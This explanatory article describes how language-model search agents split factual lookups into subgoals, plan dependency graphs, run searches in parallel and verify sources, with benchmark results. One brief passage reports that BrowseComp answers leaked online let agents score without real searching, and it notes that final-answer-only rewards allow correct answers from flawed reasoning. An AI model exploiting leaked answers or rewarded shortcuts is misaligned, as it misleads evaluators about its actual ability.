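# How language-model agents split a factual lookup into parallel searches and checks

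## What does an agent do when it is asked to look up a fact?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time, following patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Without tools, it can answer a factual question only from what it retained from that training. This is enough to name the capital of France, but often not enough to give a figure that changed last year or a detail that appears on a single obscure page. The model's wrong answers can also be as fluent as its correct ones.

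Developers give language models tools for looking up facts, usually a search engine and a program that opens web pages. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop and reads each result before deciding what to do next. The simplest agents search one step at a time. An agent can also plan its search. It splits the question into smaller ones, runs independent searches in parallel, chooses which sources to try and in what order, and decides in advance what an acceptable answer would look like.

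### The loop

Each round of the loop is called a turn. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and then makes a tool call, which is a single request such as running a search or opening a page. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the next turn begins. *DR Tulu 2*, a paper by Chen, Faria and colleagues on training search agents, describes the same cycle, in which the agent keeps issuing queries and receiving search results until it reaches an answer.

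Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke, in *SubSearch* (2026), write it as a sequence:

(t₀, s₀, c₀, …, tₙ₋₁, sₙ₋₁, cₙ₋₁, tₙ, a)

Each t is a stretch of reasoning, each s a search, each c the text it returned, and a is the answer. No search follows the last stretch of reasoning, tₙ, because the model has judged its information sufficient. The full record of reasoning, calls and results on one question is called a trajectory, and the condition that ends it is the stopping rule. SubSearch sets a loose rule in its prompt, which allows the model to search any number of times and to answer once it needs no more outside knowledge. Other systems add a hard limit on turns or tokens.

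Trajectories vary widely in length. Some questions take two searches, but Chen and colleagues note that a single run often requires hundreds. Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark scores, records that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence allowed its AREX-2 agent up to 1,500 turns. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window, and every page the agent opens uses some of it up, so long runs outgrow the window. A common remedy is compaction, in which the system replaces the older part of the trajectory with a summary, though the summary can omit a detail the agent needs later. In the run of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that Steel.dev lists, the agent had a budget of 10 million tokens and the system compacted the text at 200,000.

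An agent can also make several tool calls in one turn that run at the same time, which is called parallel tool calling. SubSearch has a modest version of this, in which the model may put up to three sub-questions into one search request. It is prompted to do so only when the question has independent parts, such as different entities to compare. In a more elaborate arrangement, a lead agent plans and delegates to subagents, each of which carries out one part in its own context window.

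### Why one search often fails

Many questions aren't answered on any single page. For example, one page may give the number of branches one bank has, and another page the number for a second bank, with no page comparing the two. A search for the comparison then returns pages about one of the banks or about banking in general. The agent has to find each figure separately and compare them itself.

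Other questions describe their target without naming it. One of the worked cases in SubSearch is "Which team did Joe Buck's father broadcast for?" The agent's first query returned pages about Joe Buck, an American sportscaster, which name his father as Jack Buck. The agent needed that name before it could ask whom Jack Buck broadcast for (the reference answer is the St. Louis Cardinals). Each smaller fact the agent has to find is called a subgoal. Here the second subgoal needs the result of the first, so running both searches at once would not have helped. A dependency graph is a diagram with an arrow wherever one subgoal needs the result of another.

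Sources can also disagree, and a single search may return only one version. When the SubSearch agent looked up the Italian bank UniCredit, one retrieved text described a network in 17 European countries and a presence in another 50 international markets, while another from the same query described a network spanning 50 markets in 17 countries. These descriptions contradict each other, but an agent that had seen only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

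### A small example: two banks

The question "Which bank has more branches, CITIC or UniCredit?" also comes from SubSearch. CITIC is China CITIC Bank, a large Chinese lender. The question is easy enough to plan by hand, and a careful plan might look like this.

| Part of the plan | China CITIC Bank | UniCredit |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal | Find its number of branches | Find its number of branches |
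| Primary source | The bank's latest annual report | The group's latest annual report |
| Fallback source | Its interim report or a stock-exchange filing | Its quarterly results or company profile |
| Likely trap | Branches and sub-branches counted separately | One country's subsidiary mistaken for the whole group |

Neither subgoal depends on the other, so an agent can start both searches in the same turn. It has to wait for both numbers before comparing them.

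A primary source is the body or document in which a fact originates. For a bank's branch count, that is the bank itself, and its annual report also gives the date its figures apply to. The agent uses a fallback source when the report is missing or unreadable, or doesn't give the count. An encyclopedia article can also help, mainly by pointing to a document that the agent can then open.

The plan also needs a success criterion, a condition set before the search that an answer must meet. Here, both counts should refer to the same year-end, use the same definition of a branch, and cover the whole banking group. If UniCredit has published its report for a given year and CITIC has not, the agent should use the latest year that both banks' reports cover. If the banks define a branch differently, the agent can compare them under each definition. If the same bank has the higher count each time, the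 difference in definitions doesn't affect the answer. Otherwise, the agent should give both results and say that the answer depends on the definition.

Until it passes these checks, "UniCredit" or "CITIC" is only a candidate answer.

### What the agent actually did

Petcu and colleagues print the full trajectory, in which the agent is much less careful than the plan above suggests. The agent ran on a small model that they had trained to split up questions, and it searched a stored set of texts. It began by reasoning that it needed information about China CITIC Bank, but then searched for UniCredit's branches. It searched for CITIC's in the next turn. The slip added a turn but did not harm the result. The paper's diagram shows the two searches side by side, and the caption of the printed trajectory refers to parallel subqueries, but in the trajectory the agent ran them one after the other.

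The agent took branch counts of 773 for CITIC and 8,500 for UniCredit from the returned texts and answered "UniCredit", which matches the reference answer. Several things in those texts could still have misled it.

The CITIC figure is from the fourth quarter of 2011. The retrieved text includes that date, but the agent's reasoning and the shortened snippet in the paper's diagram both omit it. The main article gives no date for the UniCredit figure. A nearby sentence mentions a football sponsorship that lasted until 2018, but this doesn't establish the date of the branch count, because editors often update one sentence of an encyclopedia article without updating the sentences around it. The agent therefore compared a figure from 2011 with one from an unknown year and treated both as current.

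The definition of a branch is also unclear. The CITIC text lists 78 branches and 622 sub-branches, which add up to 700, but then gives a total of 773 branch offices without explaining the other 73. Depending on what counts as a branch, CITIC has 78, 700 or 773.

The first text the agent received was about UniCredit Bank Romania, a subsidiary, and gave a count of 208 branches. The agent did not use this number, which covers only the Romanian bank. An agent that took 208 as the total for all of UniCredit would have compared it with 773 and wrongly answered "CITIC", even though the figure is real and comes from a page with UniCredit in its title.

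All this matters little for the question as the test set poses it, because UniCredit's figure is about eleven times CITIC's, and none of the three ways of counting CITIC's branches comes near to closing the gap. But banks open and close branches, and snippets this old cannot establish which of the two has more in 2026. They also cannot support an answer to a slightly different question, such as how many more branches UniCredit has. The scoring does not detect these problems, since it compares the agent's final answer with the reference answer and gives full credit for a match. Petcu and colleagues point out that a model can reach a correct conclusion through flawed reasoning when only the final answer earns a reward.

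### The test sets

Researchers test search agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Four benchmarks come up repeatedly in work on planned search.

BrowseComp is the best-known benchmark for this task. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes it as a set of 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science, history, politics and geography. People wrote the questions to be hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers. They also confirmed that the systems of the time, including ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, could not solve them. The agent works on the open web and, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), has to combine fragments of evidence from several websites.

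Testing agents on the open web is realistic but difficult to control. Pages change or vanish, search engines differ, and when an agent fails, it can be hard to tell whether the model reasoned badly or the search engine never returned the right page. BrowseComp-Plus addresses this by having agents answer 830 questions using a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Because the documents stay the same, a researcher can change only the model or only the search engine and see how the results change.

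*BrowseMaster* (2025) describes GAIA as a test of reasoning, web browsing and general tool use, so a GAIA score reflects more than search skill. DeepSearchQA, from Google DeepMind, includes many questions that require a complete list of answers. An agent can fail these by stopping too early, even if everything it has found is correct.

### Current scores

Models now solve nearly all of BrowseComp, which was once nearly unsolvable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 91.5% for the new model. The other figures below are from Steel.dev, and the months show when the scores appeared.

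| Model | Standard run | With several agents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 91.5% | – | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 90.8% | – | July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 91.2% | – | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 90.4% | 92.2% | July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 88.0% | 93.3% | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 77.9% | – | December 2025 |

Anthropic has since released the models in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), on November 9, and OpenAI has followed GPT-6 Astra with the models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Many experiments on planning used models from 2025 that scored far lower. These experiments can still show whether one way of searching beats another, but their absolute scores are out of date.

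A BrowseComp score depends on the rest of the system as well as the model. Steel.dev lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 78.6% with one method of managing the context window and 69.0% with another. The search engine and the number of turns also affect the score. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, tested four models with four search providers in August 2026, under limits of 1, 5 and 25 search turns. Claude Opus 5 with 25 turns scored highest, at 89.0% (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 91.3%). That is close to the 90.8% in the table, which came from a different setup.

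An agent may also get some answers right without searching well. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the public web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, so an agent can come across them in its search results.

Older scores often have considerable random error because a full run is expensive and academic groups test on samples. *BrowseMaster* used 200 randomly chosen BrowseComp questions. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* set aside 120, half for developing agents and half for validation. For a system that gets about half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±7 percentage points on 200 questions and ±13 on 60. A five-point difference between two agents in such a study may well be due to chance.

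## How does an agent split a question into subgoals?

The CITIC and UniCredit question is easy to split because it names both banks and needs the same figure from each. Harder questions rarely divide so neatly. To split one, an agent has to work out which parts need results from other parts, which depends on the question's structure. Most factual lookups are a chain, a comparison, a set of clues, a list, or a combination of these.

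### Four shapes of question

In a chain, each step needs the result of the step before it. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is a physical therapist. The agent starts from a 2023 article, which leads to the recipient of a Gracie Award (an American media prize), then to a coauthored conference study, and finally to the therapist.

```
2023 article → award recipient → conference study → therapist
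```

As in the Joe Buck question, none of these steps can run in parallel. At most, an agent can try several phrasings of the same step at once.

An agent can split a comparison into lookups that don't depend on each other. For example, one question in MultiHop-RAG, a test set whose questions each draw on several news articles, is whether Apple introduced the AirTag tracking device before or after it launched the fifth-generation iPad Pro. The agent can start looking up both dates immediately.

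```
AirTag date   ──┐
                ├→ which came first
iPad Pro date ──┘
```

Each half of a question can also require a chain of searches. In *GAP* (2025), a model writes out its dependency graph before it searches. In one plan, it looks up the capitals of France and Germany in parallel, then the populations of both capitals in parallel, for a total of four searches in two rounds.

```
capital of France  → its population
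capital of Germany → its population
```

Some questions give a set of clues that describe a single target without naming it. One question in BrowseComp-Plus asks for a fictional character who sometimes breaks the fourth wall, received help from selfless ascetics in his backstory, is known for his humor, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man, a comic-book hero.

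```
breaks the fourth wall    ──┐
helped by ascetics        ──┤
humor                     ──┼→ character
under 50 TV episodes      ──┘
```

An agent can search for all of these clues at once, but the ascetics in the backstory are a more useful clue than the humor, because very few characters have such a backstory and a great many are funny.

The last shape is a list to fill in, such as "Which Nordic capitals have more than 700,000 inhabitants?" The agent first needs the members of the list and can then look them all up in parallel.

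```
            ┌→ Copenhagen ─┐
            ├→ Helsinki   ─┤
capitals   ─┼→ Oslo       ─┼→ those above 700,000
            ├→ Reykjavik  ─┤
            └→ Stockholm  ─┘
```

This list is short and closed. If the question is about every film shot in a certain town, there may be no single page that lists them all, and the graph keeps growing as the agent finds new titles. The rows also have to be the same kind of thing. *TreeSeeker* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent compiling a list of administrative units in Xinjiang, a region of western China, and abandoning one line of search because it kept mixing prefectures with counties, which are smaller units.

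Once an agent has a dependency graph, scheduling the searches is mechanical. The planner in *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) sorts the subgoals into layers by their depth and runs each layer in parallel. A subgoal that needs nothing else can have depth 1. Any other subgoal v is one layer deeper than the deepest subgoal u that it needs:

ℓ(v) = 1 + max ℓ(u)

The graph can't contain a loop, because each subgoal in the loop would need another's result before it could start. A directed graph without loops is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The chain above has four layers with one subgoal in each, so it takes at least four rounds, no matter how many searches the agent can run at once.

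Sang and colleagues tested whether successful searches have the structure expected for the question. They reconstructed a graph from each of 1,350 trajectories, produced by five agents on 270 questions, and drew an arrow wherever the results of one query helped to form a later query or supported the answer. They expected most of the evidence to feed directly into the answer when the clues were independent, and to run along one main path when the clues formed a chain. A score based only on how well the graph fit these expectations ranked a correct run above an incorrect run by the same agent about 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with 50% for guessing. This association doesn't show that better planning caused the success, because an agent that comes across the right page early will also leave a tidier graph, whether or not it planned well.

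### From prompts to graphs

Talmor and Berant in 2018, and Min and colleagues in 2019, trained models specifically to break complex questions into simpler ones, which large language models could later do with a prompt alone. In 2022, Press and colleagues described a "compositionality gap" in GPT-3 models, which answered some two-step questions wrongly even though they answered each step correctly when asked separately. A model might correctly name a book's author and give that person's birth year, yet fail when asked for the birth year of the book's author. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms the gap in newer models, including some from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families.

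Press and colleagues proposed self-ask, a prompt with worked examples in which a model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and repeats this until it can answer the original question. Software can also send each follow-up to a search engine and insert the result into the prompt. In least-to-most prompting, which Zhou and colleagues introduced the same year, the model first breaks the problem into a list of simpler ones, then solves them in order with the earlier answers in its prompt. Agents today still differ in whether they choose each subgoal after seeing the last result, as in self-ask, or choose them all beforehand, as in least-to-most.

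By 2025, several systems had replaced the list with a dependency graph. Unlike a list, which gives only an order, a graph also shows which subgoals don't have to wait. The usual test, as in *GAP*, is that one subgoal depends on another if and only if it needs the other's output as input. *TURA* (2025) applies the same test to planning a trip to Beijing. The route-planning step needs the hotel and the attractions, so it waits for both, but the weather search can start immediately.

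The planning prompt that Shi and colleagues wrote for TreeSeeker has the model divide a question into one to five goals and declare which goals depend on others. It covers dependencies at length, apparently because models tend to declare too many, and gives examples of false ones. Finding a company's revenue, for instance, does not depend on finding the year it was founded, even though both concern the same company. The prompt's default is "When in doubt, declare NO dependency", because needless dependencies delay work that could run in parallel.

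That default suits comparisons better than chains. The prompt also includes a rule that goals which gather information should almost always have no dependencies, but in the Joe Buck question both steps gather information and the second depends on the first. TreeSeeker can still handle a short chain within a single goal, because each goal has its own search tree that grows as results come in. But if the planner splits the chain across two goals and marks them as independent, the second starts without the name it needs.

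### What makes a subgoal usable

A search engine receives only the words of a query, not the original question, the agent's reasoning or the results of earlier searches. A subagent with its own context window also lacks this information unless the lead agent passes it on. Most rules for writing subgoals follow from this lack of context.

| Draft subgoal | Problem | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Which team did he broadcast for? | "He" has no referent | Which team did Jack Buck broadcast for? |
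| Branches and profits of CITIC and UniCredit | Four facts in one query | Number of UniCredit branches at the end of 2025 |
| When did the AirTag come out? | Could mean the announcement or the first sale | Date on which Apple announced the AirTag |

An agent can easily replace a pronoun in a query once it knows the name. If it writes the plan beforehand, it doesn't know the name yet, so the plan needs a placeholder. *GAP* writes the search for the French capital's population as "population of {s1}", where s1 is the search for the capital. The result of s1 replaces the placeholder before the population query runs.

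Each subgoal should also target one fact. *AtomicRAG* (2026) describes the target as a single, self-contained piece of evidence. When a query mixes several facts, the search engine has to match all of them at once, and it may return pages that mention each one without establishing any of them.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, measured how much advice of this kind helps. They wrote 1,608 questions about invented future events involving real companies, athletes and other entities, so that no model could answer from memory. Another model simulated the search engine, using a fixed set of facts for each question. They compared agents given only basic instructions with agents whose prompt also explained how to write narrow queries, for example about one attribute of one entity.

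The explanation raised the accuracy of Tongyi DeepResearch from 7.4% to 19.1%, of Qwen3-32B from 18.4% to 27.2%, and of MindWatcher 32B from 38.6% to 44.2%. A longer prompt with worked examples raised MindWatcher's accuracy to 47.5%, but Qwen3-32B did worse with it than with the short one. Youtu Agent 7B, which hardly searched, gained nothing from either. When the researchers supplied all the facts, the same models scored between 67% and 91%, so most of the difficulty lay in collecting the evidence.

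The size of these gains probably doesn't carry over to the real web. The simulated search engine didn't return the facts whenever a query combined several entities or attributes, so the test favored narrow queries by design. A real search engine will often return a useful page for a broad query. The experiment does show that many agents don't work out on their own how to query an unfamiliar search tool, and that a short explanation can help them.

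The remaining rule is to carry over every constraint the subgoal needs. The first rule in the query-planning prompt of *ScholarGym* (2026), a test of how models gather research literature, is to preserve all key points of the user's query. This matters in the AirTag question because Apple announced the AirTag and the fifth-generation iPad Pro on the same day in April 2021 but began selling them about three weeks apart. If one subgoal returns an announcement date and the other a sale date, the comparison is worthless even though both dates are correct.

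This rule can conflict with the rule of one fact per subgoal, since a query that includes the entire question is no longer narrow. A workable compromise is to keep the constraints that define the fact (the date, the unit, the place, what counts as a branch) and leave out those that concern other facts.

Where a constraint appears in the search also matters. Sang and colleagues first counted a constraint as covered if any query in the run had used it. On BrowseComp, this measure did no better than chance at separating correct runs from incorrect ones. An agent can search for a clue, find nothing, and then ignore the clue when it answers. When they counted only constraints on the main path of evidence leading to the answer, the measure ranked the correct run higher 76% of the time.

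### Question's Gambit

Question's Gambit (September 2026) is a module that splits the question once, before the agent begins its own search. It is designed for questions made of many clues.

1. A language model extracts the clues from the question. Each should be a single condition that a document could confirm independently of the others, in 5 to 20 words, with any names, dates and numbers included. The average question yields 9.6 clues.
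2. The module searches for each clue and retrieves three documents.
3. GPT-4.1 uses these documents to write additional search text for the clue, in the vocabulary that such documents use. A clue about someone who "breaks the fourth wall" might gain phrases like "addresses the reader".
4. The module searches again for each clue. The new query joins together the clue, the additional text and the whole original question, and returns up to 1,000 documents.
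5. It merges the lists and removes duplicates, which leaves about 2,500 documents.
6. A reranker, a model that scores how well a document matches a query, compares each of these with the whole question. The agent receives the top five as titles with short excerpts.

The agent then searches in the usual way, and its instructions require it to open at least one document before it answers. As an exception, the instructions allow the agent to start by searching directly for a distinctive phrase from the question if someone might have written that phrase word for word.

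Nearly ten lists of up to 1,000 documents each combine into about 2,500 documents, so the lists must overlap heavily. This overlap is to be expected, since every query contains the entire question and the clues change each search only a little.

The designers added the module to Pi-Serini, an existing agent that searches with BM25, a standard method that scores documents by the words they share with the query. They ran the new version on all of BrowseComp-Plus and compared its accuracy with Pi-Serini's published results.

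| Model | Pi-Serini | With Question's Gambit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 90.5% | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.1% | 79.0% | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 71.4% | 76.9% | 5.5 |

With GPT-5.5, wrong answers fell from about 140 to 79. All three gains are statistically significant, even after correcting for three comparisons. Two runs of the GPT-5.5 version on a 50-question development set scored 90% and 92%, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the gain.

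With GPT-5.5, the module raised the share of answer-holding documents that the agent opened or cited from 56.1% to 75.9%. The share that Pi-Serini's searches returned rose less, from 94.4% to 98.1%, because few were missing to begin with. An agent reads only a small part of what its searches return, and the module moved the right documents to where the agent would see them.

The comparison with Pi-Serini adds the clues, the rewording and the reranker all at once, so the accuracy figures measure their combined effect. It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from splitting, because a reranker could move good documents to the top without any clues.

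GPT-5.5 still got 79 questions wrong, but only 3 of them because the searches returned no document with the answer. Better splitting could do little for the other 76. In 53 of these, the searches returned such a document but the agent never opened or cited it. In the remaining 23, it opened or cited one and still answered incorrectly.

The module costs about 5 cents per question, out of a total of roughly 55 cents, and takes a median of 28.5 seconds. GPT-5.5 then makes fewer searches, which offsets some of this. On the 50 development questions, the average fell from 12.2 searches to 10.4, but the median time per question still rose from 59 to 88 seconds.

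The control test used 200 questions from MultiHop-RAG, which mostly name the articles, companies or events they concern. With the module, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 77.0% and GPT-5.5's from 81.0% to 81.5%. These gains are two answers and one answer, which could easily be chance. The module had little to uncover in these questions, and it neither noticeably helped nor hurt.

### When splitting hurts

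Some experiments have found that splitting a query makes the first search worse. In *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (2026), a study of queries with several conditions, searching with the whole query beat searching with its parts at every query length. The split searches often missed the target documents entirely and returned more documents that were plainly wrong. Splitting did help at the next stage, when the system reranked the documents it had found.

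Question's Gambit does roughly the reverse, splitting the question for searching and using the whole question for ranking. It most likely avoids the problem because step 4 keeps the full question with each clue, which preserves the clue's context.

Another BrowseComp-Plus question includes clues that are too broad to search for on their own. The target is a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. It has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal, while another holds a PhD. A search for "one author holds a PhD" would match most of the scientific literature. The West Bengal clue is narrower but still matches thousands of people. Both clues become useful once the agent has a candidate paper and can look up its authors, so they belong in the later checks rather than the opening searches.

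A question may also be too simple to gain from splitting. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that splitting can make results worse when the original query is already specific, because the extra queries add noise. In a few cases, none of the extra queries found better evidence than the original had. Some systems therefore check whether a question needs splitting first. *AtomicRAG* splits a question only when a measure of its complexity passes a threshold, and *TURA* skips its graph planner for simple queries.

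A hidden dependency is harder to guard against, because the wording of a question may give no sign of it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* when they split BrowseComp-Plus questions, which list their conditions as though they were independent, into sequences of smaller ones. Human annotators had to check that each part could be answered from the parts before it, and they discarded the whole question if any part needed something that came later. Only 221 of the 830 questions remained. That figure doesn't measure how common hidden dependencies are, because the researchers had already removed questions that an agent could answer in one session, and annotators also rejected splits for other faults.

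Question's Gambit treats BrowseComp-Plus questions as sets of separate clues, while Sang and colleagues chose 150 questions from the related BrowseComp benchmark as examples of chains. Both descriptions can be right, because the clues all help to identify one target, but some refer to a person or document that the agent must identify first. An agent that searches for everything at once will find useful results for some clues and very little for the dependent ones. If it treats the missing results as evidence against a candidate, it may discard the right answer.

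### Planning everything first or one step at a time

An agent usually discovers a hidden dependency only after it has started searching, which is a reason to plan one step at a time. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) has the best data on how well models do each kind of planning. Its 4,209 cases cover general tool use, including tasks with images and video, so only some of them are lookups.

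In 1,109 of the cases, a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. In another 900, it receives a partly finished run with the results so far and predicts the next one to three actions. A language model gives the plans a strict grade, which they pass only if they fully work, and a partial-credit score from 0 to 1.

| Model | Whole plan correct | Next steps correct | Whole plan, partial credit | Next steps, partial credit |
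|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 0.62 | 0.73 |

On the strict measure, all 12 models did worse at whole plans. The two columns come from different tasks, but Sun and colleagues also found whole plans harder when they compared both kinds of planning on the same 300 samples. Some of the gap arises because a plan with more steps has more chances to go wrong. If each step of a ten-step plan independently has a 95% chance of being right, the complete plan has only a 60% chance. Every model's accuracy also fell as it went from predicting one action ahead to two and then three.

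Partial-credit scoring changes the pattern for the strongest models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on whole plans than on next steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same on both. Their failed plans were mostly close to correct, and an agent might fix them as it works. GPT-4o's plans were much further off. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

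Irrelevant tools also reduced accuracy more for whole plans than for next steps. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 55.4% on whole plans, but only from 85.3% to 78.7% on next steps. A model that plans everything at once has to choose the correct tool many times before it sees any results.

A plan can still help an agent. Sun and colleagues had three models carry out 200 tasks in each of two simulated environments, with and without a plan written beforehand. The plan improved the score in five of the six comparisons and slightly lowered it in the other. In the ToolSandbox environment, for instance, GPT-4o scored 76.3 without a plan, 79.2 with one, and 83.3 when it revised its plan after a critique. Revised plans gave the best result in all six comparisons, but the critiques came from Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model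 than those it was criticizing.

In a separate test, models reviewed their own work against a list of common planning errors. Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy on whole plans doubled from 29% to 58%, but its accuracy on next steps dropped from 78% to 74%. Reviewing helps more with a long plan than with choosing the next search, where it can lead a model to abandon a good decision.

Many agents therefore make a plan and change it as they go. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) describes an agent that reviews its plan between rounds and can add steps, reorder them or drop searches that have become redundant. The paper supports this design with earlier findings that sequential reasoning beats parallel "self-consistency", which means making several attempts at the same problem and taking the most common answer. Those findings have little bearing on an agent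 that runs searches for different facts in parallel.

How much an agent can plan in advance depends mostly on the structure of the question. For a comparison or a short closed list, it can write the complete plan before the first search. For a chain of lookups, it can write a plan with placeholders, which works as long as each step returns the kind of result the next one needs. For a set of clues, it can plan the first searches, but what it should do next depends on which candidates they return.

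## What is gained by running searches in parallel?

When a plan shows that two lookups don't affect each other, an agent can run both in the same turn and wait once instead of twice. This saves time and usually money. It may also help the agent answer more questions correctly, although the evidence for that is weaker.

### Several calls in one turn

Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, a Salesforce study of "wide and deep" search, write a turn with one tool call as

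(Rₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ)

where Rₜ is the model's reasoning in turn t, Aₜ is the call and Oₜ is the result. With m calls per turn, each turn becomes

(Rₜ, {Aₜ⁽¹⁾, …, Aₜ⁽ᵐ⁾}, {Oₜ⁽¹⁾, …, Oₜ⁽ᵐ⁾})

The model still reasons only once in the turn, and it writes all m calls before it sees any results, so no call can use what another one finds. The number of calls per turn is the agent's width, and the number of turns is its depth.

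Some systems allow only one call per turn. In one of their tests on invented events, for example, Chen and colleagues instruct the agent to end its turn after each call and wait for the result. Most commercial models allow more. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Parallel tool use*, Claude models may make several calls in one response by default. The developer's software can run them at the same time or one after another, but it has to return all the results together in the next message. Returning them in separate messages makes the model less likely to make parallel calls later. A model sometimes batches two calls that depend on each other. The software can then return an error for the one that failed, and Claude repeats that call in the next turn.

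### The longest chain sets the time

Suppose an agent has to find out four things about a museum: who designed it, how many visitors it had last year, its floor area, and where its architect was born. The lookups take 20, 30, 25 and 40 seconds, and the last can't start until the first has found the architect's name.

```
architect (20 s) → birthplace (40 s)    60 s
visitors (30 s)                         30 s
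floor area (25 s)                       25 s
```

One after another, the lookups take 115 seconds. If each starts as soon as it can, they take 60 seconds, the length of the longest chain. In general, if subgoal v takes d(v) seconds, it finishes at

F(v) = d(v) + max F(u)

where the maximum runs over the subgoals u that v needs, and is zero if it needs none. The total time is the largest F in the graph. Speeding up the visitor search would save nothing here, because it isn't on the longest chain.

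An ordinary agent would take 70 seconds rather than 60, because it receives the results of a turn together and can't search for the birthplace until the visitor numbers arrive at 30 seconds. The same delay affects any system that finishes one layer of the dependency graph before starting the next, as *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does for general tool use. A system can avoid the delay by starting each lookup as soon as that lookup's own prerequisites are done.

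These sums also leave out the model's reasoning time, which can exceed the search time. *HierSearch* (2025) estimates 2.30 seconds for a web search and 12.57 milliseconds for each token of reasoning, so 300 tokens of reasoning take 3.8 seconds. Three searches in three turns, with 300 tokens before each, take about 18 seconds. The same three searches in one turn take about 6 seconds, provided the model doesn't reason longer before a batch than before a single search. Most of the 12 seconds saved come from reasoning once instead of three times.

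### The Wide and Deep experiments

Lin and colleagues tested what happens when an agent must make a fixed number of calls per turn. Their main experiments used GPT-5 at medium reasoning, but they also tested Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models. The questions came from BrowseComp, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

The agent had a Google-based search tool and a tool that opened a page and passed it to a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which extracted the information the agent had asked for. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agent could also run Python code.

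To fix the width, the researchers inserted a message before every turn requiring the agent, if it used tools at all, to make "at least m but not more than m+1 function calls". They had first put this rule in the opening instructions, but the agent followed it less reliably there. Another message gave the number of turns left, and at the limit the agent had to answer with whatever it had found.

The table gives GPT-5's accuracy on the first 100 BrowseComp questions, with the average number of turns in brackets.

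| Turn limit | 1 call per turn | 2 calls | 3 calls | 5 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% (9.7) | 45% (9.6) | 48% (9.2) | 53% (9.1) | 56% (10.0) |
| 25 | 55% (20.3) | 62% (17.4) | 68% (16.0) | 65% (15.6) | 67% (13.4) |
| 50 | 60% (31.9) | 63% (26.5) | 66% (21.0) | 64% (18.4) | 65% (15.7) |
| 100 | 66% (45.7) | 68% (27.1) | 68% (23.8) | 60% (19.9) | 63% (15.2) |
| 150 | 70% (49.8) | 66% (26.2) | 73% (21.0) | – | – |

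Without any tools, GPT-5 answered 8% correctly. With one call per turn and a limit of 300 turns, it reached 67%.

When turns were scarce, agents that made more calls per turn did better. With a limit of 10 turns, accuracy rose with every increase in calls per turn, from 44% to 56%. With 25 turns, agents making three calls per turn scored 13 points higher than those making one. With 50 turns or more, the pattern mostly disappeared, and at 100 turns the two agents making the most calls per turn scored lowest.

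Making three calls per turn also saved time and money. A run with one call per turn and 66% accuracy cost $102.5 for the 100 questions and took an average of 1,522.6 seconds per question. A run with three calls per turn and 68% accuracy cost $65.7 and took 904.2 seconds per question, so it was 36% cheaper and took 41% less time. Two of the three-call runs scored 68%, and Lin and colleagues don't specify which one these figures describe. If it was the one with a limit of 100 turns, its average turn took 38 seconds, compared with 33 in the one-call run, even though it contained three times as many calls.

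Lin and colleagues report similar benefits for the other commercial models and the other two test sets. The open models gained little. With three calls per turn, DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 38% to 39%, and its average number of turns fell from 78.0 to 52.5. Qwen3-235B went from 8% to 11%, but its average number of turns rose from 18.5 to 52.1.

### Which differences could be chance?

Each score in the table rests on 100 questions. If an agent's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score on n questions is

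√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 66% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±9. The margin for the difference between two such scores is about ±13 if the runs are independent. These runs used the same questions, and different settings tend to miss the same ones, so the real margin is probably smaller. It depends on how many questions one run gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are 20 such questions, a difference of 9 points is enough to exceed the margin.

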